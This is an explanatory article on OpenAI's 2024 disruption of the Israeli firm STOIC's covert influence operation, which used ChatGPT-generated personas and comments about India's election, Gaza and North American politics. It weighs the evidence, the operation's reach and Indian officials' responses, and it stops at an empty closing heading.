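# OpenAI's 2024 disruption of the STOIC influence operation targeting India's election

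## Who is STOIC, and what was happening in India in May 2024?

On 30 May 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* that it had disrupted five covert influence operations in three months. STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran one of them. A small part of that operation's output was social media comments that criticised India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and praised the opposition Congress party. The last round of voting in India's general election was two days away, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in the BJP government, cited the news as evidence of foreign interference.

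### Influence operations and the firms that sell them

A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they want. A comment can be accurate, or simply state an opinion, and still be part of such an operation if a hired stranger posts it under the name of an invented voter. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, polices a narrower category called coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) defines this as people working together to manipulate public debate, with fake accounts central to the effort. Meta removes these networks for how they behave, regardless of what they post or whether they are foreign or domestic.

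The work is fairly mundane. An operator needs accounts, which it can create in bulk, hijack from their owners or buy from "account farms", businesses that sell ready-made profiles. It adds profile pictures, often made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of AI that produces portraits of people who do not exist. It may also set up a website or two posing as a news outlet or a citizens' group. The accounts then reply to politicians and newspapers, link to the websites and like one another's posts to make the content look popular. More recently, operators have started using text generators such as ChatGPT for some of the writing.

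Governments can run influence operations with their own staff or hire a firm. Alessandro Accorsi of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, explained in CyberScoop's *Israeli influence operation highlights global disinformation industry* that Israel has a well-established industry of such firms. Former military officers founded many of them, and they work in what Accorsi called "a gray zone", advertising the technology without stating its purpose. Hiring a firm also gives the client deniability. David Agranovich, who directs Meta's policy on disrupting such threats, told CyberScoop that these services widen access to sophisticated influence capabilities while "hiding the client who's behind them". An investigator can therefore have good evidence against a firm and still not know who paid it.

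The sales claims deserve some suspicion. In 2022 reporters working with Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists, posed as clients and met an Israeli operator known as "Jorge" three times online and once in an office in Israel. In his presentation, Jorge boasted of 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful. Marc Owen Jones, the disinformation researcher who first exposed part of STOIC's network, thinks such products are rather crude but easy to pitch as "some kind of miracle cure for bad publicity".

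### The 2024 general election

India's general election fills the 543 seats of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, and the party or alliance with a majority forms the government. About 970 million people were registered to vote in 2024. The Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, spreads the voting over several weeks so that officials and security forces can move from region to region. In 2024, people voted on 19 April, 26 April, 7 May, 13 May, 20 May, 25 May and 1 June, and officials counted the votes on 4 June.

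Narendra Modi's BJP, in power since 2014, was seeking a third term at the head of the National Democratic Alliance. The Indian National Congress, or Congress, was the largest party in an opposition bloc. The BJP won 240 seats and Congress 99, so Modi stayed prime minister but needed allies for a majority.

OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), a case study of the STOIC network, which OpenAI nicknamed Zero Zeno, dates the network's first comments about India to early May, when two of the election's seven rounds of voting were over. OpenAI announced the disruption after the sixth round, on the day campaigning ended for the seventh.

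### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI had anticipated operations like this in a statement of 15 January on the year's elections worldwide, which listed "scaled influence operations" among the abuses it meant to prevent (OpenAI, 2024). It did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning and lobbying, because it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. It also prohibited chatbots that pretended to be real people or institutions, and applications that discouraged people from voting.

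On a strict reading, the campaigning rule covers building products on top of OpenAI's models, and someone who asks ChatGPT for a partisan comment is not obviously building anything. The concrete help for voters was also mostly for Americans. ChatGPT would send people with questions about US voting procedures to CanIVote.org, an official information site. In May OpenAI added a similar pointer for the European Parliament election. The statement included no equivalent for Indian voters.

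OpenAI officials met members of India's Election Commission in February 2024 and presented the steps the company was taking against misuse of AI in the coming election, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, whose story gives no details of those steps. That same month, 20 companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, pledged to fight AI content that misleads voters.

### The firm

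STOIC's website said "a team of experienced political and business strategists" founded the company in 2017. For *OpenAI uncovers political influence operations around the world*, the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist searched the company registry and found no evidence that STOIC existed. A source told the newspaper that STOIC was founded later, during the pandemic.

Calcalist identified STOIC's founder and chief executive as Ido Stossel, a veteran political activist. Stossel had consulted for an Israeli Labor Party campaign and was one of several Israeli consultants who worked for Albania's Socialist Party in the 2021 election, which it won. According to STOIC's website, a co-founder who served as chief technology officer had worked on seven political campaigns in three countries, including for Likud, Labor's long-standing rival. Their mix of clients makes the two men look like contractors,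 and nothing in their known careers suggests a personal stake in Indian politics.

STOIC advertised campaign-management software, research on political opponents and a system it called Stoic AI. The last of these, by the firm's description, automatically produced text, images and video on topical subjects and distributed them to the relevant platforms. Calcalist noted how closely the pitch resembled the conduct that Meta and OpenAI had just described. It is suggestive, though a sales page cannot show which AI models the system ran on or what any customer bought. (Calcalist also wrote that the India content favoured the ruling party. That is a mistake: OpenAI described it as anti-BJP.)

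### Gaza, Canada and the United States

The network grew out of the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In early February 2024 Jones drew attention to fake accounts on X attacking UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Within two weeks the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, had identified more than 130 suspicious accounts (*Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA*, 2024). The accounts targeted US politicians with the allegation that UNRWA employed Hamas members who had taken part in the 7 October attack.

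The Israeli watchdog FakeReporter was also studying the network and found hundreds of fake profiles on X and Facebook. It concluded in *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024) that the profiles mainly targeted American legislators, especially Black members of the House and Senate, to create an impression of broad American support for Israel. The execution was often clumsy. When Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, posted about fire safety, one account replied that "Hamas is perpetrating the conflict".

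Canada came next. On 28 March, DFRLab described a group called United Citizens for Canada, which claimed to be a non-profit organisation of worried citizens, in *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024). DFRLab found at least 50 Facebook accounts, 18 Instagram accounts and more than 100 X accounts boosting the group's warnings about Muslims in Canada.

Much of the evidence came from timing. Fifteen X accounts without profile pictures appeared on 18 February, hours before the group's X account. Four days later, another fifteen with GAN-generated portraits appeared within minutes of one another. Four Facebook accounts replied to three of the group's posts with the same "OMG can't believe it!" One post about the supposed danger in Canada used a photograph taken in India in 2006, and four accounts replied that they could see a Hamas flag in it, though it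 showed no such flag. DFRLab found signs of collaboration with the accounts that had attacked UNRWA, but it could not determine who was behind either set.

By April the network had turned to American universities. Its accounts began to promote The Good Samaritan, a website with a map that marked campuses green or red according to how safe they supposedly were for Jewish students. FakeReporter traced a related web address to a server that also hosted the Canadian group's site and three others, including one that posed as an anarchist site and argued against a Palestinian state on the grounds that anarchists should oppose all states. In April and May, more than fifty X accounts accused Qatar of sponsoring disorder at the campus protests. In *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024), DFRLab noted a possible link between these accounts and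 the UNRWA accounts, and OpenAI listed Qatar among the STOIC network's themes. The network added India to its themes in the same weeks.

### Meta's takedown

Meta named STOIC on 29 May, a day before OpenAI did. Meta had started investigating after reading DFRLab's work on X, and it removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 Pages and one Group. It also banned the firm and sent it a cease and desist letter demanding that it stop breaking Meta's rules.

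Franklin and colleagues describe a network that was already struggling before the investigation started. Automated systems kept disabling its accounts, and the operators kept replacing them. The operators appear to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Real users who noticed the comments often called them propaganda. About 500 accounts followed the Pages, fewer than 100 had joined the Group, and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. FakeReporter, which also counted followers on X, found more than 40,000, but Meta said many of those may have been bots.

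Meta's description of the STOIC network does not mention India. The same document does mention India in an unrelated case, in which a network from China with 37 Facebook accounts posed as Sikhs, posted in English and Hindi, and criticised the Indian government. Meta removed that network early too.

Outsiders cannot check Meta's evidence that STOIC ran the operation. The company told CyberScoop that it had relied on "a combination of technical and behavioral indicators" and would not elaborate, for fear of teaching others to evade detection. More of FakeReporter's evidence is open to checking. The operators of the websites had accidentally exposed their source code, which referred to an account on GitHub, a service where programmers store their work, under a name close to that of STOIC's co-founder. Two items on that account were labeled "stoico_back" and "farm_back". The second was a basic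 tool for creating and managing social media users in bulk. Both were later removed. This evidence is circumstantial, but it came from a separate inquiry and points to the same firm.

### Who paid

On 5 June 2024, a week after Meta's announcement, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which handles relations with Jews abroad, had commissioned the campaign aimed at Americans. The newspaper said the ministry allocated about $2 million and hired STOIC in October 2023. It cited documents, including a message that gave the budget, and four Israeli officials, and said it had verified the connection with four current and former members of the ministry. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz published a similar account the same day.

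The ministry denied any connection or joint activity with STOIC. In a statement that Israel's embassy in Ottawa gave to the Canadian Press, whose story the radio station CKOM carried, it called any suggestion otherwise "completely unfounded and inaccurate". The minister, Amichai Chikli, accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers, Huo reported for NPR in *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (2024). Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called for an investigation.

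Canada's unit for countering foreign disinformation made its own inquiries and corroborated "elements" of the claims, but could not decisively attribute the network to a state, a spokesperson said in Global News' *Canada confirms ‘elements’ of alleged Israeli misinformation campaign targeting politicians* (2024). The government still raised its concerns with Israel.

The reporting on the ministry's role is detailed and draws on several people with inside knowledge, so it remains credible despite the flat denial. But it covers the American campaign and cannot be assumed to apply to everything STOIC did. The network also posted in Hebrew praising the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, which has no evident link to American opinion on Gaza. The Histadrut told Calcalist that it had never hired the firm. A contractor can use the same accounts for several customers, so the $2 million is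 not evidence of who, if anyone, ordered the comments on India.

### STOIC since 2024

STOIC gave no public account of itself in those weeks. It did not respond to The New York Times or NPR, and its media adviser, Haim Greidinger, told Calcalist, "No comment." The firm deleted LinkedIn posts promoting its AI campaign services, and its page there disappeared. On 5 June, the influence campaign was still active on X, and the Canadian group's website was still online.

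There is little evidence of what the firm did after that. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) later described another set of accounts that resembled the earlier ones and sometimes backed Donald Trump. The resemblance is weak evidence of a common operator, particularly because one Israeli official had told The New York Times that other companies may have run their own campaigns.

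Other Israeli firms have since attracted the same kind of scrutiny. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab examined BlackCore, an influence-for-hire company operating in several countries, in their *Research Note* (2026). BlackCore had trained government employees in Angola, and the course included launching a supervised influence operation.

The same month, The Jerusalem Post summarised a New York Times investigation into IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant prompting, to run about 1,000 fake accounts. The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, ahead of the country's elections. OpenAI could close STOIC's accounts, but DeepSeek may have no customer account to close because users can download and modify its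 model. IntelEye disputes that this was an influence campaign. Its co-founder Maor Sellek called it defensive research and said the agents' attempts to boost engagement had not been very successful.

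## What did OpenAI find and stop, and how strong is the evidence?

DFRLab and Meta had studied STOIC's network through the accounts that posted its comments. OpenAI could also see what the operators asked its models to write and search social media for the same text. It found the India comments this way. Most public information about them comes from a few sentences and one screenshot in OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), the full report behind its 30 May announcement.

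### How the operation worked

The operators gave OpenAI's models details such as age, gender and location, and the models produced fictional personas with short biographies for social media profiles. The operators also used the models to write and edit comments and web articles. They posted the comments mainly on Instagram, Facebook and X. Other material appeared on four websites made to look like those of activist groups, including the Canadian group's site and The Good Samaritan.

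STOIC seems to have aimed for volume. OpenAI grouped it with Bad Grammar, a Russian network on Telegram, as an operation that generated large numbers of short comments. An Iranian group in the same report used OpenAI's models for long articles instead. All five operations in the report mixed AI output with older kinds of material, such as text that people had written themselves and memes from around the internet.

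Many of the fake accounts used GAN-generated portraits. The operators reused some of the portraits, even though new ones are easy to download. Sometimes two accounts with the same face replied to the same post.

To simulate interest, one account would post a short text written by the models, often about Gaza, and other accounts would post replies the models had also written. The accounts also replied to well-known people, usually off topic. When the American television host Laura Ingraham posted about Donald Trump's taste in music, one account replied with a comment about Qatar "buying up" America. Franklin and colleagues noticed the same kind of off-topic replies on Facebook and associated them with spam and unsophisticated influence networks.

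The operators also moved accounts from one topic to another. An account that had posted concerns about Canada might later post about the United States, India or the Histadrut. This saved them from building new personas for every campaign, but it also helped investigators connect the campaigns.

The models refused to supply personal information when the operators tried to research people in Israel who had commented publicly on the Histadrut. Political comments are harder to block because a request for a few lines criticising the BJP looks much the same whether it comes from a voter or a contractor with fifty fake accounts. OpenAI therefore has to look at the pattern of use and at where the text ends up.

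### The comments about India

India was the last of six themes OpenAI listed. In early May the network began aiming English-language content at audiences in India, with comments that criticised the BJP and praised Congress. OpenAI did not disclose which policies or politicians the comments discussed. It described no website for the Indian campaign and no content in Hindi or any other Indian language. Using only English would have limited the audience, since most people in India do not speak it.

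OpenAI's one illustration shows three comments that a single X account posted between 1 and 4 May. The first appears to be an attempt to build a persona, the second is about Canada and embeds a post from the network's main Canadian account, and the third is about India. If the comments are in date order, the one about India went up on 4 May, three days before the third round of voting.

This account is the best public link between STOIC and the Indian election. It promoted the Canadian campaign, which Meta and FakeReporter had separately connected to the firm, and turned to India within days. But it is only one account, and OpenAI did not explain how it traced the wider cluster to STOIC. OpenAI published four web addresses to help other researchers find related activity. All four belong to the websites about Gaza and relations between Jews and Muslims, so they are little help in finding the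 India comments.

OpenAI also thought the network was preparing a campaign aimed at Ghana, which was due to hold an election that December. OpenAI gave no further details.

### What the ban did

OpenAI closed the accounts that STOIC's operators were using to access its models. It said in its announcement that "technically we disrupted the activity, not the company". OpenAI's usage policies prohibit deception about who wrote something, including attributing generated content to people or organisations that do not exist. OpenAI also shared threat indicators, the technical traces that help identify an operation, with other technology companies.

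OpenAI could not delete posts on X or Facebook, so comments already online stayed there until the platform or the operators removed them. It also could not stop STOIC from writing more by hand, using another company's model or trying to open new accounts. On Facebook, the operators had kept replacing the accounts they lost.

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) reports that operators usually turn to its models after they have obtained email addresses and social media accounts, but before they publish anything. Blocking them at that point can work well. For example, OpenAI blocked an operation it called A2Z, which focused mainly on Azerbaijan and its neighbours but also commented on European politics. The social media accounts that OpenAI had identified then stopped posting throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. OpenAI made no similar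 claim about the accounts that had posted about India.

According to the May report, OpenAI stopped "some activity" about India's elections less than 24 hours after it began. The word "some" means that other activity could have lasted longer. In October, OpenAI dropped that qualification and wrote that it had disrupted the comments about the elections in under 24 hours. Neither version gives an exact date or the number of comments. It is also unclear whether the 24 hours began when the operators first asked for text about India or when the first comment appeared online.

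OpenAI said its own AI tools let it complete the investigations in its May report in days, when they might otherwise have taken weeks or months. A response within one day suggests that it was already watching STOIC's accounts when they turned to India, which would make the speed more believable but less impressive. OpenAI has not said when it began watching the firm or whether it closed all the accounts at once.

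OpenAI published its findings on 30 May 2024, nearly four weeks after the India comment on X, and the BJP complained about the delay, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. OpenAI's later web copy of the case study is dated 1 May, in the middle of the election, but the findings were not public by then. The same page reproduces comments from as late as 4 May, and the full report includes checks on other networks from 20 and 23 May.

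### How far the comments spread

Ben Nimmo, who wrote OpenAI's May report, had earlier devised a way to compare the reach of influence operations. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published, Nimmo proposed six categories:

1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads within one community on several platforms, or among several communities on one platform.
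3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream news organisations amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

OpenAI put the STOIC network in Category 2. The network had posted on several platforms and websites, but OpenAI found no evidence that people outside it had significantly amplified the content. The YouTube channel for the Canadian campaign had one video, which nobody had watched by 25 April. OpenAI rated the operation as a whole and did not rate the India comments separately. If those comments appeared only on X and stayed within one community, they would belong in Category 1.

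OpenAI cautioned that the likes and replies investigators could still see might be incomplete, because Meta and X had already disabled many of the accounts. Meta, which could examine its own records, also found that the network had failed to win over real users. That is reassuring about Facebook and Instagram, but OpenAI cited no comparable assessment from X, where its India example appeared.

Nimmo intended the scale to rest on evidence that other researchers could observe and check. They can check little in this case because OpenAI did not list the social media accounts and many have disappeared. The low rating is still plausible, because it fits Meta's findings and a brief run of English comments from obscure accounts was unlikely to reach many people during an Indian general election.

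A separate objection is that the scale suits campaigns that need to go viral, but works less well when an operator can succeed without wide exposure. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, makes this argument with the example of an influence-for-hire service that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025, which used fake personas to promote its clients' political narratives. The objection partly applies to STOIC's American campaign, whose intended audience included individual legislators. It matters less for India, where hundreds of millions of people were voting and a few comments that almost nobody read could hardly have changed the result.

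Despite the low scores, Nimmo warned that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them. "This is not the time for complacency," he said in a report on the website of the American public broadcaster KQED. OpenAI has since found an operation that was more successful at getting published. According to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* (2026), Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to prepare articles criticising the American war against Iran, and roughly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen publications.

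OpenAI's findings also cover only the operations it caught. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned against reading too much into the May report, because other operations might remain undiscovered (Nover, *Generative influence*, 2024). Decode, a project of BOOM, found at least eight chatbots in OpenAI's own GPT Store that people had made for the Indian elections, in breach of the company's campaigning rules. The chatbots, which were later removed, show that OpenAI's enforcement had gaps, though they were not covert influence operations.

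### The replies of 12 May

Meta named no Indian target in its account of the network, and FakeReporter's June 2024 findings do not cover India either. These omissions are weak evidence against OpenAI's finding, since Meta was describing activity on Facebook and Instagram and FakeReporter was mainly tracing websites. However, OpenAI was the only source for the India finding for more than six months.

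Possible support came in December 2024 from a DFRLab study of more than fifty X accounts that had mostly attacked Qatar. Five accounts with Indian names had also replied in English to Indian politicians. On 12 May, the day before the fourth round of voting, two of them replied seconds apart to Tejasvi Surya, a BJP member of parliament, criticising the BJP in different words. Other accounts replied to Rahul Gandhi of Congress, supporting him and criticising Modi. Surya was a slightly odd target if the aim was to change votes, because his constituency, Bangalore South, had already voted on 26 April.

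One of the two accounts that replied to Surya was also among eight that used the hashtag #QatarBuysUSA to complain to Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, about foreign influence in American politics. This is the kind of switching that OpenAI had described, though a real person could also care about both subjects.

DFRLab found several connections between the larger set of accounts and STOIC. At least twelve promoted The Good Samaritan, and three linked to Non Agenda, another of the firm's websites. The accounts were new, many were created in batches on the same day, and they often posted identical text. DFRLab did not say whether the five accounts that replied to Indian politicians had promoted STOIC's websites.

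There are reasons to hesitate before attributing the newly found accounts to STOIC. Franklin and colleagues had cautioned that sharing an operation's links is not enough on its own to tie an account to it. Many of the new accounts also used a different kind of AI-generated picture from those in the known STOIC network, and X had by then suspended most of the older accounts, which made comparison difficult. DFRLab concluded that a connection was possible but hard to prove with certainty. This seems right, and perhaps a little cautious for the set as a whole, though the case for the five Indian accounts is weaker.

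If they did belong to STOIC, the network would have been posting about Indian politics for at least eight days, because OpenAI's own example includes a comment about India posted on X by 4 May and the replies to Surya came on 12 May. That is hard to reconcile with a campaign that ended within 24 hours.

OpenAI's statement could still be true. STOIC could have generated the replies before the ban and posted them later, had people write them, or switched to another company's model. OpenAI may also have been describing a single burst of activity, perhaps even one later than the comment in its screenshot, which would explain the words "some activity". In each case, OpenAI could have stopped the use of its models within a day while Indian users of X kept seeing the network's comments. OpenAI may instead have missed some of the accounts. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right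 without knowing when it detected the activity and closed the accounts.

It is unclear why the posting stopped. Forty-three of the accounts in DFRLab's set were last active on 28 May. Meta published its report on 29 May and OpenAI on 30 May, so the public reports cannot have caused the halt, although DFRLab said it came days after the two companies had exposed the network. Meta's cease and desist letter might have caused it, if the letter arrived earlier. The operators could also have stopped for reasons of their own.

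The set as a whole had little reach. DFRLab counted 289 mentions of the set's main anti-Qatar hashtag in April and May, and 66 of #QatarBuysUSA. DFRLab published no separate figures for the replies to Indian politicians.

### Who ordered the India comments

OpenAI did not identify a client for any of STOIC's campaigns. An Israeli ministry reportedly funded the one aimed at Americans, but by December 2026, no public reporting had named anyone who commissioned the comments about India.

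The content is weak evidence of who the client was. It favoured Congress, so Congress or one of its supporters could have had a motive, but so could anyone in India or abroad who wanted the BJP weakened. The network also praised the Histadrut, which denied being a client. STOIC may have had no Indian client. It sold automated political content and could have produced a few comments as a demonstration for a prospective customer, and the apparent preparations for Ghana would fit a firm looking for new markets. This is speculation, and the small scale of the India work offers little support for it, because OpenAI had cut at least part of that work short.

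OpenAI may know more than it has published, because it saw the operators' requests. But the operators could have asked for comments attacking the BJP without saying who was paying for them. STOIC would know, but it gave no details when Calcalist asked about its clients.

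## How did Indian officials and parties respond, and do their claims hold up?

Rajeev Chandrasekhar responded on X on 31 May 2024, the day after OpenAI published its findings and the day before the last round of voting. His statement, carried by the news agency PTI, appears in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Stalled Attempts by Israel-Based Company to Interfere in Indian Elections* (2024). He wrote that the BJP had been and still was a target of "influence operations, misinformation and foreign interference", and that this was "being done by and/or on behalf of some Indian political parties". He called it a "very dangerous threat to our democracy" and wanted it investigated. He added that "these platforms" could have published much earlier, "not so late when elections are ending".

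Chandrasekhar was minister of state at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). He was also the BJP's candidate in Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of Kerala (Ritam Digital, 2024), where he lost to Shashi Tharoor of Congress. Kerala voted on 26 April, so comments written in May came too late to affect that contest, but he still had an obvious interest in the national result.

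News outlets differed on which role Chandrasekhar was speaking in. Firstpost's *'Very dangerous threat'* (2024) presented the statement as the government's reaction, while Business Standard attributed it to the BJP. The difference matters because readers may assume that a minister has seen intelligence the public has not. In his post, Chandrasekhar was commenting on OpenAI's report and cited no intelligence.

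### Was the BJP a target, and of whom?

OpenAI's findings support the claim that the BJP was a target. STOIC's comments criticised the party and praised its main rival, and "foreign" is fair because STOIC is an Israeli firm. But the BJP was a late and minor target for a network that mostly posted about Gaza. The evidence does not support "misinformation", since OpenAI described the comments as critical of the BJP but did not say that any of them were false.

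Much less evidence supports the claim about Indian political parties. OpenAI attributed the operation to STOIC, which conflicts with the idea that an Indian party ran it. A party could have hired the firm, which would have made the work both foreign and domestic, as Chandrasekhar suggested. But OpenAI named no client, and nobody else has identified one for the India comments.

Chandrasekhar's post on X had not named Congress, but he went further in a television interview with Arnab Goswami, the editor-in-chief of Republic Media Network. According to Republic Bharat's *'Threat to Democracy', Says BJP After Open AI's Sensational Claim*, he offered "three clear pieces of evidence" of interference: deepfake videos that Congress accounts had spread, data from Facebook about overseas accounts campaigning against Modi and the BJP, and OpenAI's report.

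He described the deepfakes as coming from inside India. If Congress accounts did spread them, the complaint against the party would be serious, but it would not connect Congress to a firm in Tel Aviv.

It is unclear which Facebook data he meant. Meta's report of 29 May is a likely candidate, but it named no Indian target for STOIC. It also described the separate network from China that posed as Sikhs. BOOM reported that this network posted about floods in Punjab, the Khalistan movement for an independent Sikh state, and the killing of the Sikh activist Hardeep Singh Nijjar in Canada. The network also invented an activist movement, Operation K, which called for protests in Australia and New Zealand. Some of its posts criticised the Indian government, so the minister had some reason to mention it. But Meta did not link the network to Congress, and traced it to China, which is hard to reconcile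 with his description of a pattern of operations serving Western interests.

Of the three items, only OpenAI's report concerned STOIC's comments, and it does not identify who ordered them. Together, the items suggest that several unrelated people wanted to damage the BJP or the government, which is believable but differs from Chandrasekhar's claim.

### Was it a "very dangerous threat"?

OpenAI found little or no engagement with the network from real users, so it is hard to call these particular comments very dangerous. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told NPR that AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, but does not solve their main problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way.

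Chandrasekhar's post was about the election then under way, and OpenAI's report contains no sign that STOIC had affected it. His claim is more reasonable if he meant it as a general warning about the practice rather than about this batch of comments. A firm abroad can attack a party under invented names while its client stays hidden, and a later attempt might work better. Nimmo has similarly said that failed operations can suddenly reach a wide audience.

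### Should OpenAI have published earlier?

The complaint about timing is stronger. OpenAI's one example of an India comment had appeared on X by 4 May. Indians then voted on 7, 13, 20 and 25 May, in rounds covering more than half the seats in the Lok Sabha, before OpenAI published anything. Only the 1 June round remained. OpenAI has not said when in May it detected the activity, so some of those rounds may have passed before it could give a warning. But it said its investigations took days, so a gap of nearly four weeks is hard to explain by the investigation alone.

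There is a good case for telling voters at once. People deciding how to vote benefit from knowing that some of the apparent voters arguing with them are fake, and the information is of little use to them after they have voted. Early publication also lets others investigate. Indian fact-checkers could have searched for more comments while the accounts were still online, and X could have checked accounts like the two that replied to the BJP's Tejasvi Surya on 12 May, which may or may not have been STOIC's.

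Waiting to publish is also defensible. An investigator who publishes too soon may name the wrong firm or prompt the operators to delete evidence. Publicity can also give an operation attention it didn't get on its own. Hardly anyone had seen the comments, but after OpenAI announced them, national news outlets told a very large audience that someone was secretly trying to swing the election.

An announcement can also influence the vote directly. If OpenAI had announced its finding in early May, an American company would have been telling Indians in the middle of an election that a hidden operation was helping Congress, without being able to say who had ordered it. Chandrasekhar turned the actual announcement into an accusation against other parties within a day. Had it come four weeks earlier, the BJP could have repeated that accusation through four more rounds of voting.

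OpenAI has not said that it considered any of this. If it wanted to avoid affecting the vote, 30 May was an odd date to choose, because most people had already voted and those voting on 1 June heard the accusation when Congress had almost no time to answer it. It seems more likely that the India finding, which was a few sentences in a report on five operations, came out when the whole report was ready.

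OpenAI could have avoided most of these problems by warning the Election Commission privately and publishing later. The Commission could then have quietly asked the platforms to look for the comments. OpenAI had met the Commission's members in February. It also mentioned meeting policymakers and election officials in India in a letter about its election work, which US senator Mark Warner's office has put online. Warning MeitY would have been more awkward because one of its ministers was a candidate.

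There is no public sign that OpenAI warned the Election Commission or MeitY. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned sharing technical details with "industry peers" and referred to working with government only in general terms, without naming either body. Chandrasekhar's irritation suggests that he had not known, but he objected to the publication date and did not say what the Commission had been told. OpenAI could have warned either body privately.

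The complaint is fair if OpenAI told the Commission nothing. It is a weaker argument for an immediate public announcement, especially since the comments had reached so few people.

### How OpenAI has disclosed operations since

OpenAI has not settled on a timetable for these reports. It published its next large one on 9 October 2024, about four weeks before the US presidential election. According to Straight Arrow News, the 54-page report covered more than 20 attempts to misuse OpenAI's models, including activity around elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. It was again a collection of cases rather than an alert about a single one.

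OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) compiled ten case studies, including one on comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, also compiled several case studies.

In summer 2026 the reports became narrower. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Neither seems to have attracted much of an audience, and OpenAI put the activity in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI published the report anyway because the operations revealed what the operators intended and which arguments they were testing. By that reasoning, low engagement would not have justified staying silent about India. However, OpenAI had its own stake in the 2026 case, since related accounts were falsely claiming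 that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

Even a report on one operation can take longer to publish than the gap that annoyed the BJP. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered a single operation involving a supposed expert institute, and described the institute's website as it stood on 17 July. OpenAI published the report on 25 August, more than five weeks later.

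OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, dated 8 October 2026, covered one Russian and one Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that some of the Russian activity seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI said it had shared information on both cases with the relevant authorities, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI's 2024 announcement included no such statement about India.

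This looks like an improvement, but OpenAI has not turned it into a public rule. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, OpenAI promises more regular reports on misuse but sets no deadline for telling voters or election authorities about an operation. Later that month, it opened an election "war room" for the US midterms to stop its models from acting in a rogue way and people from using them against its terms, according to *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026). Election officials outside the US still depend on OpenAI to decide when to tell them about an operation.

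### How the story changed in the Indian press

Some Indian coverage was careful. The News Minute's *Israeli company attempted to influence voters by targeting BJP* mentioned the low engagement near the top and quoted Chandrasekhar's accusation as his view. Other outlets changed the finding, usually making the operation look larger or OpenAI's response more complete.

OpenAI closed STOIC's accounts on its own service, but Kerala Kaumudi's *'Comments harshly criticising BJP, PM Modi'; OpenAI shares shocking details* made the common mistake of saying that OpenAI had blocked many social media accounts, which it has no power to do. Readers would think the comments had been removed. The headline also added Modi, whom OpenAI's case study does not mention.

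Republic Bharat merged two of OpenAI's sentences into a single quotation, according to which OpenAI stopped the activity less than 24 hours after the network began generating comments about India. OpenAI had claimed that speed only for "some activity". Firstpost listed the network's content as hostile to the Histadrut, but the network had praised the organization.

Organiser's *OpenAI report reveals Israeli firm STOIC’s AI-driven anti-BJP, pro-Congress propaganda* (2024) embedded a post on X that linked the finding to a rise in Congress's social media impressions over the previous six months. STOIC's comments about India began in May, so they cannot explain most of that rise, and they drew so little engagement that they are unlikely to explain the rest.

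The most elaborate misreading came a week later, in a commentary on the website of the Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi. OpenAI had listed Canada, the United States and Israel as audiences for the whole network, but the comments about India were aimed at people in India, and the Hebrew and North American campaigns had other subjects. The commentary took all three countries to be audiences for propaganda against India. It argued that the Hebrew posts were meant to "poison the minds of Israelis" against a friendly country, and that the operators had picked the United States and Canada because both have many opponents of India and supporters of Khalistan.

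The commentary had a point when it complained that journalists had discussed the story for a couple of days without investigating STOIC. The New York Times had by then reported on the firm's American campaign, but nobody had published a comparable investigation of the Indian one.

### Replies and inquiries

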